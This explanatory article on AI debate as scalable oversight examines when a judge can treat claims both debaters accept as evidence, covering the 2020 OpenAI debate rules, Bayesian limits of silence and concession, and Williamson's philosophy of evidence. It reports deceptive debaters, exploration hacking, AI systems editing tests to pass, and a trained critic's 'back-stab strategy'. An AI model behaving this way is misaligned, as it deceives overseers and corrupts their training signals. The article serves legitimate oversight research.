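# Agreed facts as evidence in AI debate when one debater is deceptive

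## What does a debate judge decide on, and what is an agreed fact?

AI debate is a method for overseeing AI systems whose work is too hard for their overseers to check unaided. Two AI systems argue over a question in front of a judge, who may be a human or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which of them is rewarded. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It has since become a leading approach to scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

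Developers need debaters because training rewards good outputs, so someone or something has to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can do that for a sum with a known answer, but not for most research. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give the example of an AI agent that carries out a project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many small choices, and its instructions leave out some of the rules it ought to follow, such as not computing hundreds of subgroup statistics and then writing up the most surprising one. Even an expert would struggle to judge the result directly. Asking the agent to justify itself may not help much, because a human may be unable to judge the justification either, as Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) point out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

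A second AI system of similar ability can read the same work and look for flaws. The judge then only has to assess one alleged flaw, after hearing one debater attack the work and another defend it.

### The game

The simplest version in Irving and colleagues' paper has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
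4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: what one debater gains the other loses, so each plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

Their example is the question of where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is out because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge now only has to decide a question about passport processing, without hearing about beaches or winter temperatures. Debaters who play well follow one line of argument out of a very large tree of possible ones, and the judge rules on the point where that line stops. Many later protocols make this narrowing an explicit rule, called recursion, under which one disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round.

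All of this depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues call central. They treat it as an empirical question and first tested it in a toy experiment. Two debaters could see a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that saw nothing else. Given six random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images.

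Results with language models are less consistent. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged debates about little-known technologies. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve when a single adviser argued for one answer. Weaker AI models acting as judges became more accurate in some settings and less accurate in others.

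### Why the hope concerns training

Training over many debates is meant to make the debaters honest, even if the judge sometimes picks the wrong answer. If lies lose more often than they win, training reinforces honesty, and the debaters approach an equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither debater gains by changing strategy alone. Irving and colleagues hope that at this equilibrium, both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can. After training, the system can simply state its answer without holding a debate.

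The verdict is therefore mainly a training signal, and a single transcript is limited evidence that the winning answer is correct. Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, said on the podcast AXRP that a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the loser played reasonably and raised all the relevant criticisms.

An example from Li and colleagues can be used to calculate how often a single challenge exposes a lie. Suppose the judge will believe a claim if a majority of the published papers support it, and Alice says that two thirds of them do. Bob picks one of the papers she counts as supporting the claim at random and challenges it. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so Alice has misdescribed at least one sixth of the total. Bob's chance of picking a misdescribed paper is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or 1/4. Alice can therefore escape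 detection in one debate up to three times in four, even if Bob makes no mistakes. Ten independent repetitions reduce that upper limit to 0.75^10, or about 6%. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, but catching a liar reliably still takes many runs.

Buhl and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, make a similar safety argument. They assume that training has reached an approximate equilibrium, and from this they derive an upper limit on the share of answers that are wrong, but not which answers those are. They also describe an obstacle called exploration hacking, in which a debater avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. For instance, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want humans to learn about, and the judge would see only that nobody objected.

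Concessions also depend on training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The critic's reward rose as the solver's fell. The judge stayed reliable for longer than it did without a critic, and the solver's peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher. But the critic, which often conceded early in training, rarely did so by the end, even when a prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A critic's statement that it finds no flaw is therefore different evidence late in training than it is early on.

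### What the judge treats as settled

A judge cannot rederive everything, so the judge has to treat certain claims as settled and reason from them. Those claims make up the evidence base. Some are included because the judge can see that they are true. In the digit experiment, for example, a debater chooses which pixel to reveal but cannot lie about it. But most claims in a transcript are backed only by a debater's word.

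AI judges vary in how they handle such material. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let a critic agree or disagree with a proposed solution to a coding or logic problem. Debate improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models. In the other two, judges checked the solution far less often once a critic had spoken, and treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The critics in those two pairings were also no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, and five pairings are too few to show which factor explains why debate did not help.

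A judge can take a shortcut by treating as true whatever both debaters accept. An agreed fact is a claim that both accept, either by saying so or by not challenging it, and it may be false. Irving and colleagues imagine a verdict that relies on agreed facts. Two debaters dispute a step in a very long proof in category theory, a branch of mathematics that the judge does not know. They accept three statements about objects called functors but disagree about a fourth. The judge can see that the fourth follows from the other three, and so can rule on it without knowing what a functor is. However, the verdict is only as reliable as those three statements, which the judge does not understand.

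### Four ways to agree

For example, a calendar program crashes whenever a user picks 29 February, and an AI system has written a patch, a small change to the code. Alice argues that the patch fixes the bug, and Bob argues that it doesn't. The project also has tests, short programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. During the debate, Alice and Bob come to agree that the tests pass.

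Bob makes a concession if he says outright, "I accept that the tests pass." He is then on record as giving up any challenge to that claim, but he has not accepted the conclusion Alice wants to draw from it.

Bob may instead have said nothing about the tests, which leaves Alice's statement as an unchallenged claim. Silence can be evidence that a claim is true. Irving and colleagues describe a game about a photograph, hidden from the judge, in which each debater may reveal a single pixel. If Alice lies about the colour of a pixel, Bob can reveal it and win, so if he doesn't, he is admitting that she told the truth. This inference works because Bob can see the photograph and has an easy reply that would settle the matter. With the patch, he may have no way to check Alice's statement and no easy reply that would settle it. The short format also gives him a reason to stay silent, because he needs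 to defeat only one of Alice's arguments. In Li and colleagues' example, he challenges only one paper and hasn't read most of the others.

Both debaters may also assert the claim without either conceding it to the other. For example, Alice may say the patch works because the tests pass, while Bob says the tests pass but are useless. Each thinks the claim helps their own side. This can happen even with the main question, since the original game lets both debaters give the same answer. How much Bob's assertion adds to Alice's depends on whether he had his own grounds for it.

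Finally, someone may have fixed the claim before the debate began by building it into the question, as in "The patch passes the project's tests. Does it fix the bug?" In Li and colleagues' protocol, the rule for combining smaller claims into a larger one (a majority vote of papers, say) is a premise of this sort, which all parties accept at the outset. The debaters' failure to dispute such a premise is no evidence for it, because the debate was not set up for them to dispute it. Whoever wrote the premise in has to support it. Fixing a claim early can stop a debater from changing its position, but it doesn't make the claim true. In the six-pixel digit game, the honest debater won 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its answer midway, and 88.9% when the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start.

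### Three troublesome debaters

A judge can't tell from Bob's words why he said them. A deceptive debater says, denies or concedes whatever helps a wrong answer win. Kenton and colleagues produced a crude one by prompting their critic to lead the judge to the wrong verdict. Before training changed its behaviour, this critic often ignored blatant errors or conceded that openly flawed mathematics was correct. If the judge had treated those concessions as agreed facts, it would have accepted many false claims as evidence.

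A sceptical debater refuses to accept claims, sincerely or as a tactic. In another prompt, Kenton and colleagues told the critic not to suggest that the solution was correct even if it found no mistake, since it might have missed one. That is reasonable advice for a critic, but a Bob who follows it will never grant that the tests pass, however often Alice runs them. A judge who relies on agreement then has no agreed facts to decide on.

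An honest debater asserts and accepts only what it believes, but its beliefs can be wrong. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) study a cooperative alternative to debate in which two AI advisers may adopt each other's answers. Sometimes the adviser with the right answer abandons it for the wrong one, even though neither adviser has lied. They call this an agreement trap, and in their model the judge nearly always accepts the agreed answer.

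### "The tests pass"

Even setting aside the debaters' motives, the sentence could bear on the bug in several ways. It could be true and decisive, if the tests select 29 February everywhere a user can and the crash never occurs. It could be true but irrelevant, if no test uses a leap day. It could be ambiguous, if Alice means the tests the project already had and Bob also includes a new one written for this bug. And it could be false without either debater knowing, if both rely on a log from an earlier version of the patch.

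Patches that pass their tests without fixing the bug are common enough to worry about. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation group METR asked maintainers of three open-source projects to review AI-written patches. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automated tests, even after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work. Some complaints were about style, which does not affect whether a bug is fixed, but others were that the patch did not fix the problem or that it broke other code. The patches came from models released up to late 2025, so the share may be different now. Li and colleagues mention that in badly configured training environments, AI systems often edit the tests so that they always pass. OpenAI notes that the tests attached to a code change can also be too strict, because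 people write them to validate that particular change, so a failing test does not prove that a patch is bad.

When both sides accept "the tests pass", the judge cannot tell from the words alone which of these situations holds. The judge also cannot tell whether Bob agreed because he checked the claim, because he had no room to object, or because agreeing suited him. When may the judge add such a claim to the evidence base?

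## Why would agreement between opponents be evidence, and how strong is it?

The argument for trusting agreed claims is that a debater who wants to win should attack the other side's false statements. In February 2020 a team at OpenAI made this idea an explicit instruction for judges. The team had spent several months running debates in which people stood in for AI systems, as Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. One debater honestly defended the right answer to a physics puzzle, and the other defended a worse answer. One puzzle was what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after reading for at most ten minutes.

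The first debates were free-form and didn't work reliably, even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on each one. Deceptive debaters dodged questions, pretended not to understand them and steered the discussion away from the weak parts of their arguments. Judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer. So the team wrote stricter rules that required debaters to respond to each objection on the record.

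### The 2020 rules

At the start of each round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it.

1. Both debaters write an argument for their position at the same time. It consists of two to four smaller claims, and the whole thing has to fit into 250 characters.
2. Each debater then objects to parts of the other's argument, again simultaneously and within 250 characters. An objection can target a single claim or the way the claims fit together.
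3. If any rounds remain, each debater decides whether to concede or challenge each objection to its own argument. A conceded objection becomes part of that argument.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and whoever wins that round wins the whole debate. The team hadn't settled how to choose among several challenged objections, so to be conservative they let the deceptive debater choose.
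5. The debate ends when the debaters have conceded every objection or no rounds remain. The judge reads the transcript, concentrating on the final round, and decides whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection added or without it.

Debaters may also question a saved copy of their opponent about what an earlier statement meant.

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the rules with the question of how many prime numbers there are up to 20. The deceptive debater claims that there are nine. The honest debater correctly objects that there are eight: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. To defend nine, the deceptive debater has to break the total into smaller counts, at least one of which must be wrong. It claims that there are five primes up to 10. The honest debater objects that there are four, and this dispute becomes the next round. The deceptive debater then claims that there are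 two primes between 5 and 10, and the honest debater objects that there is only one. The judge now only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10, and can see that only 7 is prime.

The judge never examines the numbers from 11 to 20. If the deceptive debater reached nine by counting five primes up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, the second count is correct, and the honest debater has no reason to dispute it. That count also doesn't affect the verdict, because one false count is enough to defeat the argument for nine.

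Unchallenged claims matter more when an argument survives an attack. Suppose the honest debater argues that there are eight primes up to 20 by adding four up to 10 and four from 11 to 20, and the opponent attacks only the first count. The judge can confirm that 2, 3, 5 and 7 are the only primes up to 10. But the argument needs both counts to be right, and the judge's only evidence for the second is that one debater asserted it and the other didn't challenge it.

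### Assuming that one debater is honest

Barnes and colleagues tell the judge to treat at least one of the two debaters as "perfectly honest", meaning that it never lies or misleads anyone. A debater should therefore lose if the judge sees compelling evidence that it lied, and the judge can take a claim as true if both debaters agree on it. Suppose Alice and Bob both accept that there are four primes from 11 to 20. By assumption, at least one of them is honest and would not have accepted a falsehood, so the judge can rely on the claim without knowing which one that is. The team preferred this approach to weighing the overall strength of two arguments, which they thought could be much harder than detecting a lie.

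This reasoning fails if the honest debater is sincerely mistaken, or if it stays silent because it hasn't noticed the error.

The team's instructions for the end of a debate are more cautious than its instruction to treat agreed claims as true. If the debaters have conceded every objection and rounds remain, the judge should assume that each conceded objection would, more likely than not, have convinced the judge if the debaters had argued about it. The judge should also assume that the other claims have no obvious objections that would probably have convinced the judge. Treating a claim as true and treating it as probably valid are very different standards when a verdict depends on several such claims.

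Barnes and colleagues accept that nobody can guarantee that one debater will be honest, but they argue that assuming so can be useful even when it is false, because the judge's verdicts are used to train the debaters. If judges who follow the instruction to assume one debater is honest prefer an honest debater to any dishonest one more than half the time, then honesty is the best strategy, and it doesn't really matter how the judge rules when both debaters are lying.

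Suppose the game treats both debaters alike, so that each wins half the time at equilibrium. Suppose also that Alice's strategy involves some lying, and that an honest opponent would beat it 60% of the time. Bob can then raise his chance of winning from 50% to 60% by switching to honesty, so the original strategies were not an equilibrium. The same argument rules out every strategy that involves lying, even if the judge cannot tell which of two liars is closer to the truth.

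This proof is about where training could settle, but training may never get there. Barnes and colleagues worry that their judge might reward complete honesty without reliably rewarding a debater for lying less. A debater that goes from ten lies per debate to three might lose just as often, and then training would not push it towards telling none.

A commenter on the writeup suggests that this problem may be less serious than it looks. If debates often end when one side catches the other in a lie, the debater who lies more will usually be caught first. For example, if Alice tells four lies and Bob tells one, and each lie is equally likely to be exposed first, Bob wins four times out of five. But this depends on the judge punishing lies about side issues, and the commenter expects a cornered debater to argue that the point is irrelevant.

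The defence also gives a judge little help with a single transcript. The assumption of an honest debater could give the right incentives over thousands of training debates and still be false in the debate the judge is reading.

### What silence is worth

Suppose one debater is honest but sometimes misses things. If the honest debater made the claim, the judge doesn't need the opponent's silence as support. The case is harder when the deceptive debater makes a claim and the honest one doesn't challenge it.

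Let p be the probability that the claim is true before the judge sees how the opponent responds. Let d be the probability that the honest opponent challenges the claim if it is false, and assume that this opponent never challenges a true claim. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence,

P(true | unchallenged) = p / (p + (1 - p)(1 - d))

For instance, suppose half of 1,000 claims are true, and an opponent challenges 90% of the false claims and none of the true ones. The opponent challenges 450 false claims and misses 50. Of the 550 unchallenged claims, 500 are true, or 91%.

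An opponent's silence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 1/(1 - d), where d is the fraction of false claims the opponent catches. The odds rise tenfold if the opponent catches 90% of false claims, but only double if it catches half. The table gives the probability that an unchallenged claim is true for different prior probabilities.

| Chance that the opponent challenges a false claim | Claim starts at 10% | Claim starts at 50% | Claim starts at 90% |
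|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 67% | 95% |
| 90% | 53% | 91% | 99% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% | 99.9% |

So if a claim seemed very unlikely at first, it still has only about a 50% chance of being true after an opponent who catches 90% of falsehoods has let it pass. The relevant value of d may also be lower than the opponent's average, because a deceptive debater chooses which falsehoods to tell and will prefer the ones its opponent is likely to miss.

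Most verdicts depend on more than one claim. If ten unchallenged claims each have a 91% chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all ten are true is only about 39%. Raising that to 90% would require each claim to be about 99% likely. If each claim starts at even odds, the opponent would have to catch roughly 99% of false claims.

Real claims are rarely independent. For example, an opponent who is bad at date arithmetic may miss several errors about leap years. At the extreme, if the ten claims are either all true or all false, the chance that they are all true is 91%, the same as for a single claim. A judge who doesn't know how the claims are related can't tell where between 39% and 91% the chance lies.

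The result also depends heavily on the opponent's honesty. If there is a one in five chance that the opponent is dishonest too and would let any falsehood pass, the chance that a false claim is challenged is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and the probability that an unchallenged claim is true falls from 91% to 78%. A judge who assumes that one debater is honest ignores this drop.

Silence is also weaker evidence if the opponent sometimes challenges true claims. If it does so with probability f, silence multiplies the odds by (1 - f)/(1 - d) instead. For an opponent who challenges 90% of false claims and 60% of true ones, silence raises the odds by a factor of four, so a claim that started at 50% reaches 80%. If the opponent challenges true and false claims equally often, its silence gives the judge no information.

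### When it pays to concede

The value of d depends on the opponent's incentives as well as its skill at spotting errors. A debater who spots an error still has to decide whether objecting is worthwhile, and a debater who faces a bad objection has to decide whether to challenge it. Under the 2020 rules, the winner of the new round wins the whole debate, so a debater who challenges an objection risks losing the debate over that one point.

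Opponents can agree on a false claim even when one of them is arguing for the truth. Suppose Alice is defending the right answer and has a strong case, and Bob raises an unsound objection about a confusing side issue. If Alice concedes the objection, she wins 90% of the time. If she fights it, she has to explain the side issue to a judge who may not follow, and she wins 85% of the time. If she only cares about winning, she should concede, and both debaters will then have accepted a false objection.

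Bob loses nothing by trying this, since he wins 10% of the time if Alice concedes and 15% of the time if she fights.

The judge has been told to assume that a conceded objection would more likely than not have been convincing, but in this example it would have convinced the judge only 15% of the time. In general, Alice gains by conceding whenever the objection's chance of success is higher than her chance of losing after she concedes. If she would lose 10% of the time after conceding, her concession shows only that the objection had a better than 10% chance. The judge's instruction is justified only if Alice would lose at least half the time after conceding. A concession is therefore weak evidence when the debater is very likely to win even after making it.

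Barnes and colleagues noticed this problem and write that they are "pretty sure this is not a correct description" of how the judge should update. In their example, a deceptive debater has a 10% chance of winning, so it has a reason to raise any objection that gives it a better chance. The honest debater has a reason to challenge the objection only if doing so gives it a better chance of winning than conceding would.

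They also explain why the instruction is hard to fix. What a judge should infer from a concession depends on when debaters concede, and debaters decide when to concede by predicting what the judge will infer. For example, judges might learn that strong debaters often concede unsound side points, and stop holding those concessions against them. Conceding would then hurt a debater's chances of winning even less, so debaters would do it more, and a concession would be even weaker evidence.

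Silence has the same problem, because a debater with a 90% chance of winning has little reason to raise a sound objection that it would win only 85% of the time. Suppose an opponent notices 95% of false claims but finds it worthwhile to object to only 60% of those. Then d, the share of false claims it challenges, is 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%, and an unchallenged claim that started at even odds is about 70% likely to be true, well short of 91%.

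Later in 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described a rule meant to stop deceptive debaters from dragging debates out by raising the same question again and again. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to pursue a dispute further. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses which dispute to pursue, and if both will, one of them is picked at random. Under this rule, an unchallenged claim is one that neither debater thought worth losing points to contest.

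The same revision lets debaters state probabilities, so we can work out what disagreement a debater's silence might hide. Barnes and Christiano describe a claim that the honest debater thinks is 98% likely and the deceptive debater calls 99.99% likely. If the judge picked whoever gave the higher probability to what turned out to be true, the deceptive debater would win 98% of the time. They therefore use a proper scoring rule, under which a debater gets the best expected score by reporting its real belief.

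Suppose the honest debater gives a claim a 98% probability, its opponent gives 99.99%, and each debater's score is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the 98% is accurate, the honest debater will score on average about 0.09 points more than its opponent when the judge resolves the claim. If another round carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the honest debater does better on average by not contesting the claim. The judge is then left with an uncontested figure of 99.99% for a claim that the honest debater thinks has a 2% chance of being false. One such claim does little harm, but an argument that needs fifty of them could be much less reliable than the judge would calculate.

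### Trusting and distrusting judges

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) asked whether a judge can sensibly rely on any of these statements. In his example, the judge needs the total of a long list of numbers but can only add two at a time. Alice gives a total for the whole list and supports it with totals for the two halves. Each half can be split again, down to pairs that the judge can add.

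A judge who distrusts the debaters will see many unverified totals and perhaps one pair of numbers that they can add up, which is far too little to work out the total for the whole list. A judge who trusts the debaters believes Alice's answer from the start, so they assume that Bob's objections are probably lies. Even if Bob catches Alice in a false statement, the judge may decide that it was a slip that doesn't affect her answer, so Alice has little reason to be careful. Demski allowed that a moderately trusting judge might work, but wanted to see an argument for it. He also rejected a rule he associated with high-school debating, under which any unanswered statement counts as true, because it rewards whoever speaks last.

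Christiano replied that the judge's trust should depend on how much of the debate is left. If there is no time left, the judge should make their best guess. If there is time for N more rounds and nobody challenges anything, the judge should assume that each debater could have defended each of its statements in a debate of N rounds.

In Demski's example of adding a list of numbers, a judge who can add only two numbers needs one extra round to check a total for four, because the debater who stated it first has to split it into totals for two pairs. A total for 1,024 numbers takes nine extra rounds. Suppose Alice states a false total for 1,024 numbers when three rounds remain. Bob can make her split it three times, which narrows the dispute to a block of 128 numbers that the judge still can't add. Because Bob can't prove her wrong in time, his silence would show very little. If nine rounds remained,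 he could prove her wrong, so his silence would be much better evidence that her total was correct.

This partly answers Demski's dilemma, because the judge only has to believe that Bob could have exposed a false total and would have gained by doing so, not that Alice is trustworthy.

Christiano said the assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, silence would only show that neither debater expected to win by a significant margin in a debate of N rounds. That could be true of a false claim, for instance if nobody can find its flaw. It could also be true of two conflicting answers at once, and Christiano called what a judge can infer in that case "basically the open research question". He hoped the inferences would get stronger as N increased. In the meantime, his team told judges to assume both debaters' answers were reasonable, and he didn't think the lack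 of a precise rule was holding the research back.

Demski then pointed out that debaters who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible statement for the last turn, when nobody can reply. One turn earlier, they can say something that would take two turns to refute. He suggested ending debates at random, so that every statement would face the same expected amount of scrutiny. Christiano's approach partly addresses the problem by giving late statements less weight. He wrote that if Alice says "X because Y and Z" with no rounds left, the judge shouldn't accept X unless Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident. So a judge who hears that a patch passes its tests should check whether the debater said so in the opening argument, when the opponent could still object, or in the last sentence of the debate, when it was too late.

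Vanessa Kosoy, another participant in the discussion, thought that judges should simply give their honest opinion. She suggested that developers could make up for the weak training signal by giving the system other data, such as records of human debates. Judges could then do without a special rule about agreement, but they would still have to form an opinion about claims they can't check.

### Can debaters be paid to concede honestly?

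Demski later proposed a game with different rewards in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The judge scores each turn separately. A debater earns 1 point for a reply that appears to defeat the previous argument, and the debater who made that argument loses 2. A debater neither gains nor loses points by conceding.

These numbers are meant to discourage dishonest replies. Suppose Alice has lost an exchange and could answer with a lie that the judge would initially believe. The lie would gain her 1 point, but she would lose 2 if Bob exposed it. If Bob exposes it with probability r, her expected gain is 1 - 2r, so she should concede whenever r is above one half. If she lost only 1 point when exposed, her expected gain would be 1 - r, which is never negative, so she would have no reason to concede.

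Rohin Shah pointed out in the essay's comments that honest debaters face the same calculation. Suppose Alice opens with a lie and Bob knows how to refute it. If Alice can answer his refutation with another convincing lie more than half the time, Bob expects to lose points by speaking up, so he concedes and Alice's lie becomes an agreed fact. Demski replied that this was "really bad", and that the chance of such a reply from Alice would have to be below 50% in every case. He also added a note to the essay admitting that he had given little argument for preferring his scoring system.

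In Demski's game, the judge assesses each statement on its merits instead of assuming that unchallenged claims are true, and the later turns are there to expose arguments that fooled the judge. As a result, the judge can handle fewer kinds of question. Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, and Demski expects his version to reach the class NP. These are, roughly, problems whose answers may be hard to find but are quick to check. The original debate proposal is meant to reach PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is widely believed to be larger. It includes problems whose full justification is far too long for the judge to read. To settle those, the judge has to accept claims about large computations unless somebody disproves them.

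So when a question is too big for the judge to check, a short debate needs some version of the acceptance rule to stand in for a very long argument. The judge could manage without the rule on questions small enough to check, though it would still save time.

### Later experiments

Researchers have more recently trained AI debaters and measured the results, but their experiments were designed to answer other questions. The most relevant to agreement is *Research update*, by Lennie Wells and colleagues (2026). They trained one AI model to play both a proposer, which solved competition mathematics problems, and a critic, which attacked the solutions. A weaker model judged whether each solution was valid. In the longer version of the game, the critic spoke twice and had the last word.

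The critic learned to agree with the proposer at first, with phrases such as "the proposal appears correct", and then denounce the solution in its final turn. The judge became much more likely to reject correct solutions, even though the proposer's solutions kept getting more accurate. Wells and colleagues call this a "back-stab strategy". They say the critic made harsh and misleading attacks because it had the last word and was rewarded only for persuading the judge that the solution was wrong.

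These results come from a single training run for each version of the game, so we can infer little from them about how common the behaviour is. They do show that training can produce agreement that is unrelated to what the critic will later claim. A judge could block this particular trick by holding the critic to its opening statement, but a critic trained against that judge would probably stop agreeing.

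Ethan Elasky wrote in a comment on *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026) that concessions don't make sense in this kind of game unless the critic is rewarded for them. A critic that gives up its objections helps the proposer win and gets nothing in return under the rules.

There is also some indirect evidence for Christiano's hope that longer debates would support stronger inferences. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, researchers generated many alternative arguments and selected the ones that did best with a judge, which imitates some of the effects of training. In some settings this selection began to exploit the judge's weaknesses, and adding more rounds of debate reduced the problem. This fits the idea that a claim deserves more trust when the opponent had more time to attack it. But the finding is about the judge's overall reliability and doesn't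 show whether unchallenged claims were true.

None of these experiments tests the acceptance rule itself. Kenton and colleagues do not test it either, nor does *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), which compares debate with advice from a single model. The probabilities above therefore rest on assumed values of d, and a judge has no measured value to use instead.

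A direct test would start with questions where the experimenters know which of the debaters' claims are true. Some judges would be instructed to accept agreed claims, and others would read the same transcripts without that instruction. The experimenters would count how many accepted claims were false, counting explicit concessions separately from claims the opponent left unchallenged. They would then need to train the debaters against each type of judge and count again, because training against a judge that accepts agreed claims can reward false concessions.

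## What if a debater refuses to agree to anything?

If a judge relies on agreed facts, Bob can leave the judge with none by accepting nothing. Training may teach him to do this, since the critic that Kenton and colleagues trained had almost stopped conceding by the end of training. Philosophers face the same difficulty when they argue with sceptics, and they disagree about whether evidence has to be something an opponent will accept.

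### The sceptic's veto

Thomas Kelly's entry on evidence in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a popular picture in which disputes between people with rival theories are settled by evidence, as "a neutral arbiter among rival theories". Philosophers often argue as if this picture were right. When an opponent rejects a premise, they look for another that supports the same conclusion and that the opponent will accept, as Borges (2008) describes in *Williamson and the "Judgment Skeptic"*.

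In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson calls the principle behind this habit Evidence Neutrality and argues that it is false. The principle holds that whether a proposition counts as evidence is "in principle uncontentiously decidable". It allows that people make mistakes and get confused, but holds that a community of inquirers can always, in principle, reach common knowledge of what its evidence is, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

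His main argument is that Evidence Neutrality gives a determined sceptic a veto over what counts as evidence. Someone who doubts that the external world exists won't grant that there is a table in the room, so the table isn't evidence. The sceptic will grant that there seems to be a table, but it would also seem that way to a brain in a vat, so this does little to show that the table is there. Alice would be in the same position if Bob refused to accept that the patch passes its tests. She could fall back on "the log looks to me as if the tests passed", but Bob could agree with that and still not accept that the patch passes, because the log might be out of date.

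Williamson thinks philosophers have made this retreat without noticing. Suppose a man reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Most philosophers judge that he doesn't know the time, although his belief is true and justified. They use such cases to show that knowledge is more than justified true belief. When somebody disputes the judgement, they tend to say that their evidence is the intuition that he doesn't know. But having that intuition is a fact about the philosopher's mind, and it doesn't settle whether the man knows the time. In *Philosophical 'intuitions' and scepticism about judgement* (2004), Williamson had already urged philosophers to admit that others can always contest their evidence, and to stop using talk of intuition to hide this.

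Williamson also argues, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Williamson on Dialectic* (2010), that losing an argument to a sceptic needn't change what you believe. Nobody can out-argue a person who questions reason itself, he writes, but this doesn't oblige anyone to give up reasoning. The opposite view, that winning over opponents is the test of everything, fails its own test, because the people who deny it remain unpersuaded. Williamson allows that looking for common ground works well when both sides show restraint, but he worries about "exploitation by ruthless opponents", a phrase Borges quotes.

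### Evidence as knowledge

Williamson's alternative is that your evidence is whatever you know. He summarises the case for it in a later handbook chapter, *E = K, but what about R?*. We use evidence to rule out hypotheses inconsistent with it, we expect a good hypothesis to explain it, and we hold it fixed when we calculate how probable a hypothesis is. A falsehood would serve these purposes badly, since it could rule out a true hypothesis. So evidence has to be true, and the person using it has to have access to it. Williamson takes knowledge to be the obvious form of access. Evidence can still mislead on this account. If someone skilfully frames an innocent woman, the fingerprints are where the police found them, and her guilt is probable given the fingerprints.

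On this view, a sceptic cannot remove a fact from someone's evidence by denying it. If Alice knows that the tests pass, that fact is part of her evidence even if Bob keeps denying it.

Borges objects that this makes it too easy to be a dogmatist. In his example, Mary has seen Smith steal a library book. John suggests that she saw Smith's twin brother, and adds that the twins' mother says the brother is in town. In one version, Mary explains why the mother's word is unreliable. In the other, Mary just says she knows Smith did it, so the mother must be wrong. She is right both times, but she deals with John's doubt only in the first version, and Borges thinks this puts her in a better position to believe what she does. He adds that if a true proposition counts as evidence no matter how many people contest it, astrologers can say, just as physicists can, that their theory rests on true propositions.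 Williamson's book contains a reply of sorts, that no account of method will silence cranks, because "they always find more to say". Borges answers that he wanted a way to tell the astrologer from the physicist, not a way to silence cranks.

Cheng (2008) makes a related complaint in *Evaluating Williamson's Anti-Scepticism*. The sceptic's point was that a person who is being deceived can't tell that anything is wrong. Saying that this person has different evidence from the rest of us doesn't help them find out.

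Williamson accepts that people often can't tell what their evidence is. A zoo visitor who sees a mule painted to look like a zebra will think he knows he saw a zebra, and will wrongly count this as evidence. Williamson replies that every theory has this problem, since people also make mistakes about their own experiences.

### Sharing facts without sharing rules

Weatherson (2009), in *Evidence Neutrality*, tries to rescue the principle by separating evidence from the rules people use to reason from it. He borrows a story by Lewis Carroll in which Achilles knows that p is true and that if p then q, so he concludes q. A tortoise accepts both premises but asks him to write down, as a further premise, that q follows from them. Achilles does so, and the tortoise asks for another premise linking all three to q. This can go on forever unless Achilles stops adding premises and draws the conclusion,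 using a rule he hasn't defended.

Weatherson concludes that opponents have to agree on the evidence but not on the rules for reasoning from it. His test case is dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true. Everybody agrees that if dialetheism is true, then some contradiction is true. Weatherson infers from this that dialetheism is false, using the ordinary rule that anything leading to a contradiction is false. Dialetheists reject the rule, but he doesn't think he needs their agreement to use it.

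He also points out that communities keep their evidence uncontroversial by agreeing on procedures in advance. Footballers accept the referee's word on fouls, and anyone who wants to improve refereeing has to do it off the pitch. Engineers building a bridge accept a machine's reading of the concrete's density because somebody else tests the machine and a third party audits the testers. Someone who doubts the machine may be right, but that doubt belongs to a different inquiry. Weatherson admits that a community working this way risks excluding the people who would have told it that its methods were bad.

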